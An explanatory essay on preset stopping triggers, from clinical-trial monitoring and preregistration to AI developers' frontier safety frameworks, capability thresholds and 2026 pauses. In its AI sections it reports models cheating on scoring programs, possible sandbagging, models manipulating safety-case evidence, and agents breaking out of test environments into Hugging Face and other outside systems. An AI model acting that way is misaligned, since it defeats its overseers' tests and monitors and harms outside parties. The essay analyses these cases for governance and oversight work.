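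By-Band-Sleeve, a trial of operations for severe obesity, revised its expected recruitment rates after seeing the results of its pilot. The team had expected 60% of referred patients to be eligible and 30% of those to join, rising to 50% after 18 months. In the pilot, 74% were eligible but fewer joined than expected. The team lowered the expected joining rates to 20% initially and 45% later, and the trial continued. At the initial rates, this cut the expected number of recruits from 18 to 12 per 100 referred patients.

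Lowering a trial's recruitment targets after they are set is easier to defend than most changes to preset targets, though it is still open to criticism. Recruitment figures predict whether a trial will finish, and lowering the targets can't make an operation look more effective than it is, as lowering the standard for the operation itself after seeing patients' results would. An amendment rule can therefore be less strict about practical targets than about the results a programme exists to measure.

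### Who should decide

In clinical trials, a *data monitoring committee* usually reviews interim results. The trial's sponsor or steering committee typically appoints its members before patients enrol. They include doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, and none of them has a stake in the outcome. A written charter sets out when the committee meets and what it may recommend.

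The committee sees the results for each treatment group, but the investigators normally don't. If 60 patients have died, the investigators may know only the total, while the committee knows that 40 of them were taking the new drug. Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues (2020), in *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, use the term *operational bias* for what can happen when this knowledge leaks. Investigators who believe that patients on the new drug are doing better might recruit different patients or change how they run the trial, which would distort the final result.

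The data monitoring committee knows the most about the results but usually only advises. A steering committee, acting for the sponsor and funder, considers its recommendation and makes the decision, as happened when STAMPEDE dropped celecoxib. This leaves the decision with the people responsible for the trial. They could ignore the advice, but overruling a safety warning without seeing the data behind it would be hard to justify to an ethics committee. Small trials sometimes merge the two committees. Bishop and colleagues gave both jobs to the steering committee and judged interim analyses of outcomes unnecessary because the risks were low.

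Monitoring committees suit questions about harm and benefit. The usual candidates for deciding whether a whole programme should continue are a panel appointed by the funder and the programme's own leaders. A funder's panel can compare the programme with others and can withhold money, as the British research councils did when their panel wanted more work before the SPICE balloon flew. However, the funder chose the programme and may have praised it in public. Its panel also meets rarely and depends largely on information from the programme.

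The programme's leaders know more than an outside panel and can act the same day. Avery and colleagues give the example of recruitment that collapses because the trial manager is off sick, which is a serious but temporary problem. A panel that sees only the monthly totals might end a sound trial. The leaders can also check the screening logs to find out whether staff approached too few patients, too few were eligible, or too many refused, and each problem needs a different remedy. In a Japanese trial of antidepressants, the investigators noticed during the pilot that some patients had not reached the intended dose on schedule, so they made the dosing timetable more flexible and carried on.

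The same people's jobs and reputations depend on the programme, and they may sincerely believe every explanation they offer for a bad result. But the evidence that outsiders decide better is mixed. Bringing in a new decision-maker helped in the 1997 experiment by Boulding and colleagues, but Liang's rule backfired mainly among students who had taken over a product.

Under the beetle record, anyone on the team could be allowed to halt releases, but only the outside panel could lift a halt. The team would submit a written explanation and answer questions, then leave before the vote. This would let the panel use the team's knowledge without letting the team control the outcome. The arrangement still depends on who picks the panel. If the university chooses the members and can remove them after a decision it dislikes, they are not independent in practice, so they should have fixed terms and the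 right to publish their advice.

### How often researchers depart from their plans

Publishing a plan doesn't ensure that anyone follows it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans. The team excluded four because it wasn't clear which document was the final plan, and seven because they lacked basic details. Two raters compared the other 27 with the published studies on six points, such as sample size and statistical analysis, and then asked the authors to correct any mistakes.

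Two of the 27 studies followed their plans on every point, and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that the authors did not fully disclose. These departures were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12).

The raters counted trivial and serious departures alike, so the figure of 89% doesn't mean that nine in ten studies were misleading. Some authors said they had followed reviewers' suggestions or left out details they considered standard, such as removing duplicate internet addresses. But Claesen and colleagues gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, which lowers the figure. The sample was small and came from one journal when preregistration was new to psychology.

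Larger studies suggest that the problem extended beyond those early articles. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, examined 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed departures from their plans, with no change over time in how well studies matched those plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. Of the studies assessed, 52% omitted a hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of one.

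Medicine has required registration for longer. According to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which combines earlier reviews covering thousands of mostly clinical studies, between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcomes. This figure is the more worrying one for anyone relying on a written trigger, because a trial's primary outcome is its closest equivalent to a trigger's indicator. But it includes changes that researchers openly disclosed, because most of the earlier reviews didn't record whether changes were disclosed.

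Researchers may stay silent about departures from their plans partly because disclosing them can damage their credibility. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered a study worried that departing from a plan would have this effect. About 17% of those who had preregistered said that it had happened to them. The risk of getting caught is also low. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an analysis of 201 preregistered articles in which only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the plan.

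Giving reviewers the registered plan may not be enough either. One trial cited in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* tested this at medical journals and found no effect on discrepancies. A programme should therefore assign someone to compare the work with the plan. After each survey, the beetle programme's statistician could publish a one-page statement that lists what the record required, what the team did, and any differences. If the statement is required every year, even when there are no differences to report, admitting a small departure becomes routine.

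### An amendment procedure

Medical researchers have rules for reporting changes to a trial already under way. Dimairo and colleagues call a change *pre-planned* if the team specified it at the design stage, or at least before seeing results by treatment group, and documented it. Anything else is *unplanned*. They also distinguish *binding* rules, which a team must follow to control its false-positive rate, from *non-binding* ones, which it can overrule without affecting that rate. Readers should be able to tell when a team did not make a change that a rule called for, because this affects how far they can trust the result.

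EQUATOR Network's *16b. Interim analyses and stopping criteria*, part of a widely used reporting standard, recommends that authors state whether they planned their interim analyses before the trial began, before the monitoring committee saw any data, or later. They should also report who decided to continue, stop or modify the trial, and whether those people knew which treatment each patient had received. The guidance cites an analysis suggesting that most trials that ended early did so for reasons other than a planned interim analysis or stopping rule.

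A long programme can turn these reporting rules into a procedure for changing its triggers:

1. Whoever wants a change writes down the new wording and the reason for it, without citing the programme's own results.
2. A small group that doesn't receive the survey results votes on it between January and March.
3. After the vote, the statistician publishes what each past survey would have led to under the old wording and the new.
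4. The new version gets a number and a date, and applies from the next survey. Earlier versions stay online, with a note saying which one is in force.
5. The review panel can tighten a rule at once, but the change lapses after a year unless the group approves it.

Suppose the survey in year four finds a difference of 4.2 points, with a range from 3.2 to 5.2 after a second round of inspections, and releases stop. The team proposes raising the threshold from 3 points to 6, citing new glasshouse evidence that lilies recover from this much damage. The halt stands because the old threshold applies to results the team has already collected. But the team can show the panel the same evidence, and the panel can let releases resume. If the separate group approves the new threshold in February, it takes effect that September. Readers will be able to see from the log that the year-four result would not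 have met the new trigger, and judge whether that result prompted the change.

It is difficult to keep the group in step 2 completely uninformed. Everyone near the lake will know that releases have stopped, and the local paper may print the figures. The rule that changes apply only to later surveys is a more dependable safeguard, because it works even if the group knows everything.

People who have seen the results are often the first to notice that a rule is wrong, which is a reasonable objection to excluding them. In the Women's Health Initiative, the monitoring board asked for an extra set of figures after realising that the planned statistics were insensitive to early heart trouble. Step 5 allows changes like this because they only make the monitoring stricter. Loosening a rule takes longer, so a threshold that is too strict could stay in force for most of a year. This delay is acceptable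 in the beetle programme because its panel can lift a particular halt in the meantime. A programme whose triggers end work automatically, with no panel to appeal to, will need a faster way to correct them.

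## Choosing triggers for AI development programmes

AI companies have published triggers for their own work since 2023, mostly for dangerous abilities that no model had at the time. They usually write these triggers as *if-then commitments*. The developer promises that if a model has a specified dangerous ability, it will put specified protections in place, and will delay releasing or developing the model until those protections are ready.

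### From a threat to a pause

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. The threat in his example is that a chatbot could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, so a chatbot that offered it to everyone would greatly increase the number who could make such a weapon.

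The *capability threshold*, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the level of ability at which a model poses this threat. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep experience in the field. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

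Nobody can run that experiment, so developers have to test something else. They can ask volunteers to attempt similarly difficult laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, some with the model's help and some without. They can have human experts stand in for the model in an online chat, find out where advice helps most, and then ask the model the same questions. The cheapest test, and the most common in 2024, is a set of questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on it probably gives poor advice, though one that does well may too.

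If a model reaches the threshold, its developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A developer can check the safeguards against giving dangerous advice by hiring a "red team" to try to break them.

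A developer that can't provide both protections should not release the model or even store it. Because the rule covers storage, the developer can't wait until training ends to find out what the model can do. Karnofsky therefore expects developers to pause when early tests suggest that the threshold is near. Pausing early serves the same purpose as the gap between the threshold and the danger level in the lead-time formula.

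A second paper by Karnofsky, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), suggests how to choose thresholds. Each should be an ability that plausibly threatens losses in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and that might arrive fairly soon. Protections against it should also be hard to build, since a developer can add easy ones whenever the risk starts to look real. Fraud may not qualify, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents. Karnofsky's six candidates include helping a state's weapons programme, finding software flaws much faster, and automating AI research.

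He also proposed *limit evals*, the hardest tests a developer could run in practice. One such test would check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no harder practical test to show that, so it should act as if the danger may be real. Agreeing on this in advance settles what to do about an unclear result.

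### What the companies promise

Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks along these lines, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The table gives Anthropic's terms as of July 2026 and the other companies' terms as METR quoted them.

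| Company | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that could replace its whole research staff, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Stronger security, monitoring and testing, and an externally reviewed report |
| OpenAI | A "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or self-improvement | Halts development until it has specified adequate protections |
| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", such as automating the work of any Google team that improves AI | Continues if it judges that protections make the risk acceptable |
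| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, with a risk that Meta can't reduce | Stops development |
| Microsoft | A risk it can't sufficiently reduce | Pauses development and release |
| Amazon | A critical ability without adequate protections | Does not release the model |
| xAI | Answers to at least 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, or dishonesty in at least half of an honesty test | Model fails xAI's criteria for release |

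xAI is the only company in the table whose limits are test scores. It measures the answers on biology and chemistry with an internal test, so outsiders can't check that score. The honesty test comes from outside the company, but xAI's limit on it is very lenient, because a model that gave dishonest answers 49% of the time would pass. Meta's word "uniquely" also matters. If a rival's model already makes the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model may not meet the trigger, however dangerous it is.

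OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a lower level, "High", at which a model needs protections before release. An internal safety group advises on whether the protections are sufficient. The chief executive or a delegate then decides and can accept any remaining risk, though the board can reverse the decision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

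Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone, and it has withdrawn its earlier promise to pause.

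Several companies also decided in advance when they would test. Under the policy that METR compared, Anthropic would consider a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in method, or after six months of other improvements. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold growth a year as an example of an ordinary pace. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubled in speed, a fourfold increase would take about 3.8 months and would come first. The earlier policy therefore combines a fixed date with an event trigger, as the beetle team did.

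Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because staff were improving the tests, and that the company then extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic disclosed it. The longer interval matters more because it leaves less time to respond to what the tests find.

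### What the law adds

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. The risk levels they set must be measurable, and at least one must be a level the model has not reached. For their most capable models, they send regulators an updated report at least every six months.

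California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send a state office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

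Neither the code nor SB 53 specifies how dangerous a model has to be before work stops. Each company sets its own threshold, and under SB 53 a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate. Some companies also keep separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk levels for manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three categories in its main framework. Anyone relying on a company's trigger needs to know which document contains it and whether a regulator can enforce it.

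### Five things a developer could watch

| Indicator | What it measures | How early it warns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train a model | Before training begins | Better methods achieve the same ability with less computation |
| Capability tests | What a model can do on set tasks | During training | Weak testing, memorised answers, cheating, tests that are too easy |
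| Estimated risk | Probability and size of possible harm | Before training, in principle | Estimates of rare events differ enormously |
| Incidents | Actual harm and near misses | After something has gone wrong | Nobody notices or reports them, or luck hides the danger |
| Speed-up of AI research | How much AI accelerates its own progress | Before many of the abilities that faster research would bring | Months of data needed, and the cause is hard to isolate |

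Training compute is the easiest trigger to check. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. A developer knows roughly where a model will fall before training starts. But Barnett's paper on restraining AI cited estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls at least threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained just below a fixed limit three years from now would be as capable as one trained today with 27 times as much computation. A compute limit also doesn't separate a large, harmless model from a small one that is good at designing toxins. These weaknesses make it a better reason to hold a review than to stop work.

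Capability tests measure danger more directly, but their results depend on how hard the testers try. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once has a 10% chance of recording a success, while one who tries ten times and keeps the best answer has about a 65% chance. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

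Estimated risk would be the most logical indicator if anyone could calculate it. Suppose a protection delays a product at a cost of $1 billion and could prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion. It is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If experts' estimates of the reduction range from 0.1 to 10 points, the expected benefit is anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion, so the calculation can't show whether the protection is worth its cost. A few years without a catastrophe would barely narrow the range, as the 3/n bound shows.

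OpenAI and xAI have defined how much harm counts as severe, but according to Stelling and colleagues, no company has stated what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or an economic cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's is a hundred deaths or $1 billion.

Incidents provide the most convincing evidence, but it arrives last. Programmes can get an earlier warning by counting attempts as well as harm. After its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of models in training. The monitor alerts staff if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

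This trigger is well designed in most respects, with a named indicator, a short deadline, and a default for uncertain cases. But "expected" is weaker than "required", and OpenAI didn't announce a condition for restarting. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, so a company under pressure might be tempted to monitor fewer of them.

### One model, three task lengths

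METR publishes perhaps the best-known measure of AI ability, the *time horizon*. Its staff give a model tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. The horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. In simplified notation, they fit the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%. It would make a tempting trigger, because it is a single number in familiar units and it relates to how much work a model could do unsupervised.

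In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Cheating includes exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

Suppose a developer had promised to halt training when a model's horizon reached 40 hours, about one working week. Training would continue under a scoring rule that put the horizon at 11.3 hours, but stop under one that put the same model's horizon at 71 hours. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

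An invented example shows how much cheating can matter. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. With $\beta = 1$, the horizon is the task length $t$ multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures.

| Cheated tasks count as | Success rate | Horizon | Is a 40-hour threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | 27 hours | No |
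| Nothing (left out) | 67% | 80 hours | Yes |
| Successes | 80% | 160 hours | Yes |

The right rule for scoring tasks on which the model cheated depends on the danger being assessed. If the concern is what the model could do for a criminal, a cheated task is mostly missing data, because the model might have been able to complete it without cheating. Cheating is relevant evidence when the concern is that the model ignores its instructions, so the score should include it. A developer should choose the rule before testing. It could also commit to fixing the loophole and repeating the cheated tasks whenever the scoring rules lead to different conclusions, and to pausing training until it has the results. This would be the equivalent of the beetle team's second survey.

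A test suite also stops being informative when a model can do nearly everything in it. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that take people 16 hours each, and none that take longer. On the same curve, a model that completes 18 of them has a horizon of 144 hours, one that completes 19 has a horizon of 304 hours, and one that completes all 20 has no upper limit. A single task can therefore double the estimate, and a threshold much above 16 hours is meaningless until somebody writes longer tasks, which takes time and money.

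Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Sandbagging* means doing worse in a test than in real use. A model that could do this deliberately might stay below any threshold its developer set. The EU code requires signatories to minimise this risk, and Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research topic but has set no threshold for it. Google DeepMind has sketched two levels of ability to evade oversight but, according to Stelling and colleagues, has no rule for what risk is acceptable at either level.

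A high score is better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. Cheating or memorised answers can produce a high score, but testers can often find those by reading the transcripts. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers didn't bring it out, or that the model held back. A rule that halts work when a model passes a test lets work continue in all three cases. A more cautious rule would halt work unless the developer could show that the model had tried to pass and failed.

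Developers have already had to decide what to do when they can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In February Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an older threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model, whether or not it reached the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty because it makes the response depend less on deciding whether a model has reached the threshold, which nobody can do confidently.

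### When AI speeds up AI research

Several companies have a threshold for AI that does AI research. This threshold is attractive as an early warning because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner and leave less time to prepare, but it is very hard to measure whether an AI has reached it.

Anthropic's current threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or that Anthropic expects it to. The new pace must be at least double both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models. Both baselines are for progress made without much help from AI. For the second, it must also be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that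 progress would accelerate further if the trend continued.

A doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one, not that researchers get twice as much done. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, a doubling would mean 81-fold growth in a year. The first version of this definition could be read either way. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 and said the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance. However, the two readings differ a great deal. If progress rises only with the square root of researchers' output, for instance because computing power is also short, output must quadruple before progress doubles.

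Even a real doubling would take time to detect. Suppose a capability index normally rises by one point a month, and each model's score has a standard error of two points. The extra progress from a doubling would be distinguishable from this noise after about six months, by which time Anthropic would have made a year's worth of ordinary progress. The words "or expect" allow the company to act sooner, but only by relying on a forecast. It would also have to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips, which it is probably adding at the same time.

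OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement also has two parts. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI does not define numerically. The other, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, achieved in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), "sustainably for several months".

This part of OpenAI's threshold lags far behind the progress it measures. Three months at five times the 2024 pace is equivalent to 15 months of progress at that pace, and six months is equivalent to two and a half years. OpenAI could make three to six generational model improvements before the threshold required it to halt. If progress ran at three times its earlier speed, Anthropic's threshold could be met while this part of OpenAI's was not. An advantage of OpenAI's baseline is that it is fixed in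 2024, so the company can't hide a speed-up by changing it. Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and that estimate will become less reliable as AI does more of the work.

Both companies decide for themselves whether they have reached the threshold. At least one outside reviewer examines Anthropic's risk reports, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, approves the choice of reviewers. Their review is a real check on Anthropic's argument, but it depends on evidence that Anthropic collects.

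Stelling and colleagues want developers to set measurable thresholds with a safety margin, specify protections before they are needed, and let independent people check the results. Anthropic accepts part of this, writing that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter consequences. For example, it could hold an internal review if progress ran 25% faster than the baseline and an outside review at 50%. Small speed-ups are harder to distinguish from noise, so there would be more false alarms, but each would waste only the time spent on a review.

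### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues from the research organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion and weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers made the first assessments, two more reviewed them, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

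| Area | Best company | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. Doing so could triple the median score, which weakens the excuse that the field is too young for stronger promises. The excuse seems more reasonable for risk analysis, where even the best existing provisions score low.

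Most companies made no clear, binding promise to stop if their protections proved inadequate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI did best on this criterion with 50% each, and the other eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic said it would pause training but used weaker language about release. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. xAI's 50% looks generous, since the scoring method is supposed to penalise such wording.

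The scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company could score well with a threshold that is far too high, or score badly while being careful in private. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They also scored the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so the company's 50% for pausing does not apply to its current policy.

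They also describe a trigger that was removed. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published that August, left them out. xAI may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't tell without a public log of changes and the reasons for them.

### Stronger rules, and the case against them

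Competition is the most common reason companies give for not promising to stop. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from about 4% to 3%, and its customers may move to the other three, whose models then become more widespread. The company that pauses therefore bears nearly all the losses from pausing, while the total risk falls by a quarter at most.

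Companies have responded with exceptions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggests an escape clause, under which a developer may drop its commitments if somebody who isn't following them is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's current policy reverses this by making some commitments apply only when it is confident that its relevant competitors are meeting the same standard. The difference matters most when a developer doesn't know what its rivals are doing, because the escape clause would leave all its commitments in force, while Anthropic's policy would not apply the conditional ones.

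In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more direct solution called *coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails these tests, its developer pauses certain work and tells the others, who pause related work too. They study the ability, add protections, and resume only once they meet agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, or developers could sign a contract, share an auditor, or lobby for a law that requires it.

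Requiring every developer to pause when one reaches a trigger removes much of the disadvantage of pausing first, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, there is a 23% chance that at least one false alarm will stop them all. A company that is behind might report a doubtful result to slow the leader, and the leader might delay reporting a real one. A shared auditor that ran the tests itself would make both harder. Alaga and Schuett worried about competition law, since regulators usually object when rivals agree to stop making something. A law that required the pause would deal with that problem better than a private contract.

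Another proposal would let employees start a pause, and would require a *safety case* before work resumed. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The argument might be that the model can't do serious harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Biologists working under the 2026 American policy on dangerous research already have a similar duty to stop as soon as they suspect a problem. Many AI companies have channels for reporting concerns, but a report doesn't stop a training run.

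Staff see problems first, but if 1,000 employees could each halt a project, and each did so wrongly once in a hundred years, the company would have ten false halts a year. It could limit the damage by requiring a second signature from another team, or by ending a halt after two days unless a reviewer extended it. The people who want to restart the project will probably write the safety case, which weakens it as evidence. Anthropic says that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind such arguments, and that assessors should then consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

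The most ambitious proposal is a treaty that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, like the one Barnett's paper assumes. A treaty could bind companies that would never accept a limit voluntarily, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is "superhuman". But a compute limit would also block harmless large models, and governments would have to lower it as methods improved. Each reduction would require another negotiation, and some countries would have just built data centres that they could no longer use fully.

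Enforcement is also the main doubt about the existing commitments. The primer for the Carnegie Endowment argues that voluntary promises won't keep companies from large commercial opportunities for long, and that regulation and probably international coordination will have to follow. Partial enforcement could make matters worse if only careful developers slow down. A developer can justify strict security for model weights even if nobody else cooperates, because a rival that steals the weights can run the model without any of its protections.

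## What AI developers did when limits were reached

Until 2026, there were few cases to show whether AI companies would keep their promises to stop. That year, Anthropic withdrew its main promise before it ever had to pause, and OpenAI acted on one of its own promises when its model Astra came close to a limit. But most of the year's pauses followed incidents that no specific published trigger covered, and the company that paused usually also decided when it was safe to resume.

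### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models but could not follow its own safety procedures for them. Such promises were normal at the time. In an early comparison of three companies' policies, METR found conditions for halting development if a developer's protections were inadequate.

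The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge to pause whenever protections were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy's strictest standards became recommendations for the whole industry.

The added condition matters most in a close race. Suppose three companies with similar models all adopt the new wording, and all three find their protections inadequate. None has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if each would have paused if the others had.

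Anthropic's reason for the change is that it can't meet the strictest standards alone. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the others determine how fast AI develops. People who defend the change add that governments have been much less willing to slow AI development than supporters of these policies hoped in 2023, so a company's pledge makes less sense now than when it looked like a first step towards a rule for everyone.

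Critics can reply that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and that a promise to stop is worth little if it lapses whenever a rival carries on. Some also think the effort put into companies' policies would have achieved more if put into laws, such as liability for harm caused by AI or limits on new data centres. Defenders answer that campaigns for an outright pause have made no progress, while the EU code and California's SB 53 both draw on the companies' approach of testing models and matching protections to the results.

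The critics are right that Anthropic could have foreseen competition. Its 2023 policy had no escape clause stating when the pledge would lapse, so outsiders could not check whether that point had been reached and had to judge a rule the company had just rewritten.

In April, Anthropic gave its new Mythos Preview model only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026), it was the first AI company to restrict a new model in this way. The restriction looks like a judgement about one model rather than the result of a written trigger.

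### Two pauses that nobody had planned

In its first pause of the summer, OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model had failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests did not cover. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, gave users more control, and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions. It then restored limited access. A capability threshold would probably not have caught the problem, because it concerned the model's behaviour rather than how capable it was.

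In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from doing research work that let them run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

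For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI describes this as acting on a commitment to slow or stop whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. That commitment has no indicator or threshold, so OpenAI can cite it for any pause, but it doesn't clearly require any particular one. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A specific trigger is most useful when such signals first appear, because whoever sees them doesn't have to persuade colleagues that they matter before anyone acts.

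According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest run restarted on 28 August, once the company had put new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI set these requirements after the incident and judged for itself that it had met them. The American government also wrote its restart conditions late when it paused research on dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's condition was better because it required the company to change its systems, while the government only had to finish a policy.

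Anthropic also paused work that summer. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. On 31 August it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The Astra case came closest to how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, well before any model approached the highest level for cyberattacks, called Critical. Under the current definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended systems when given only a general goal.

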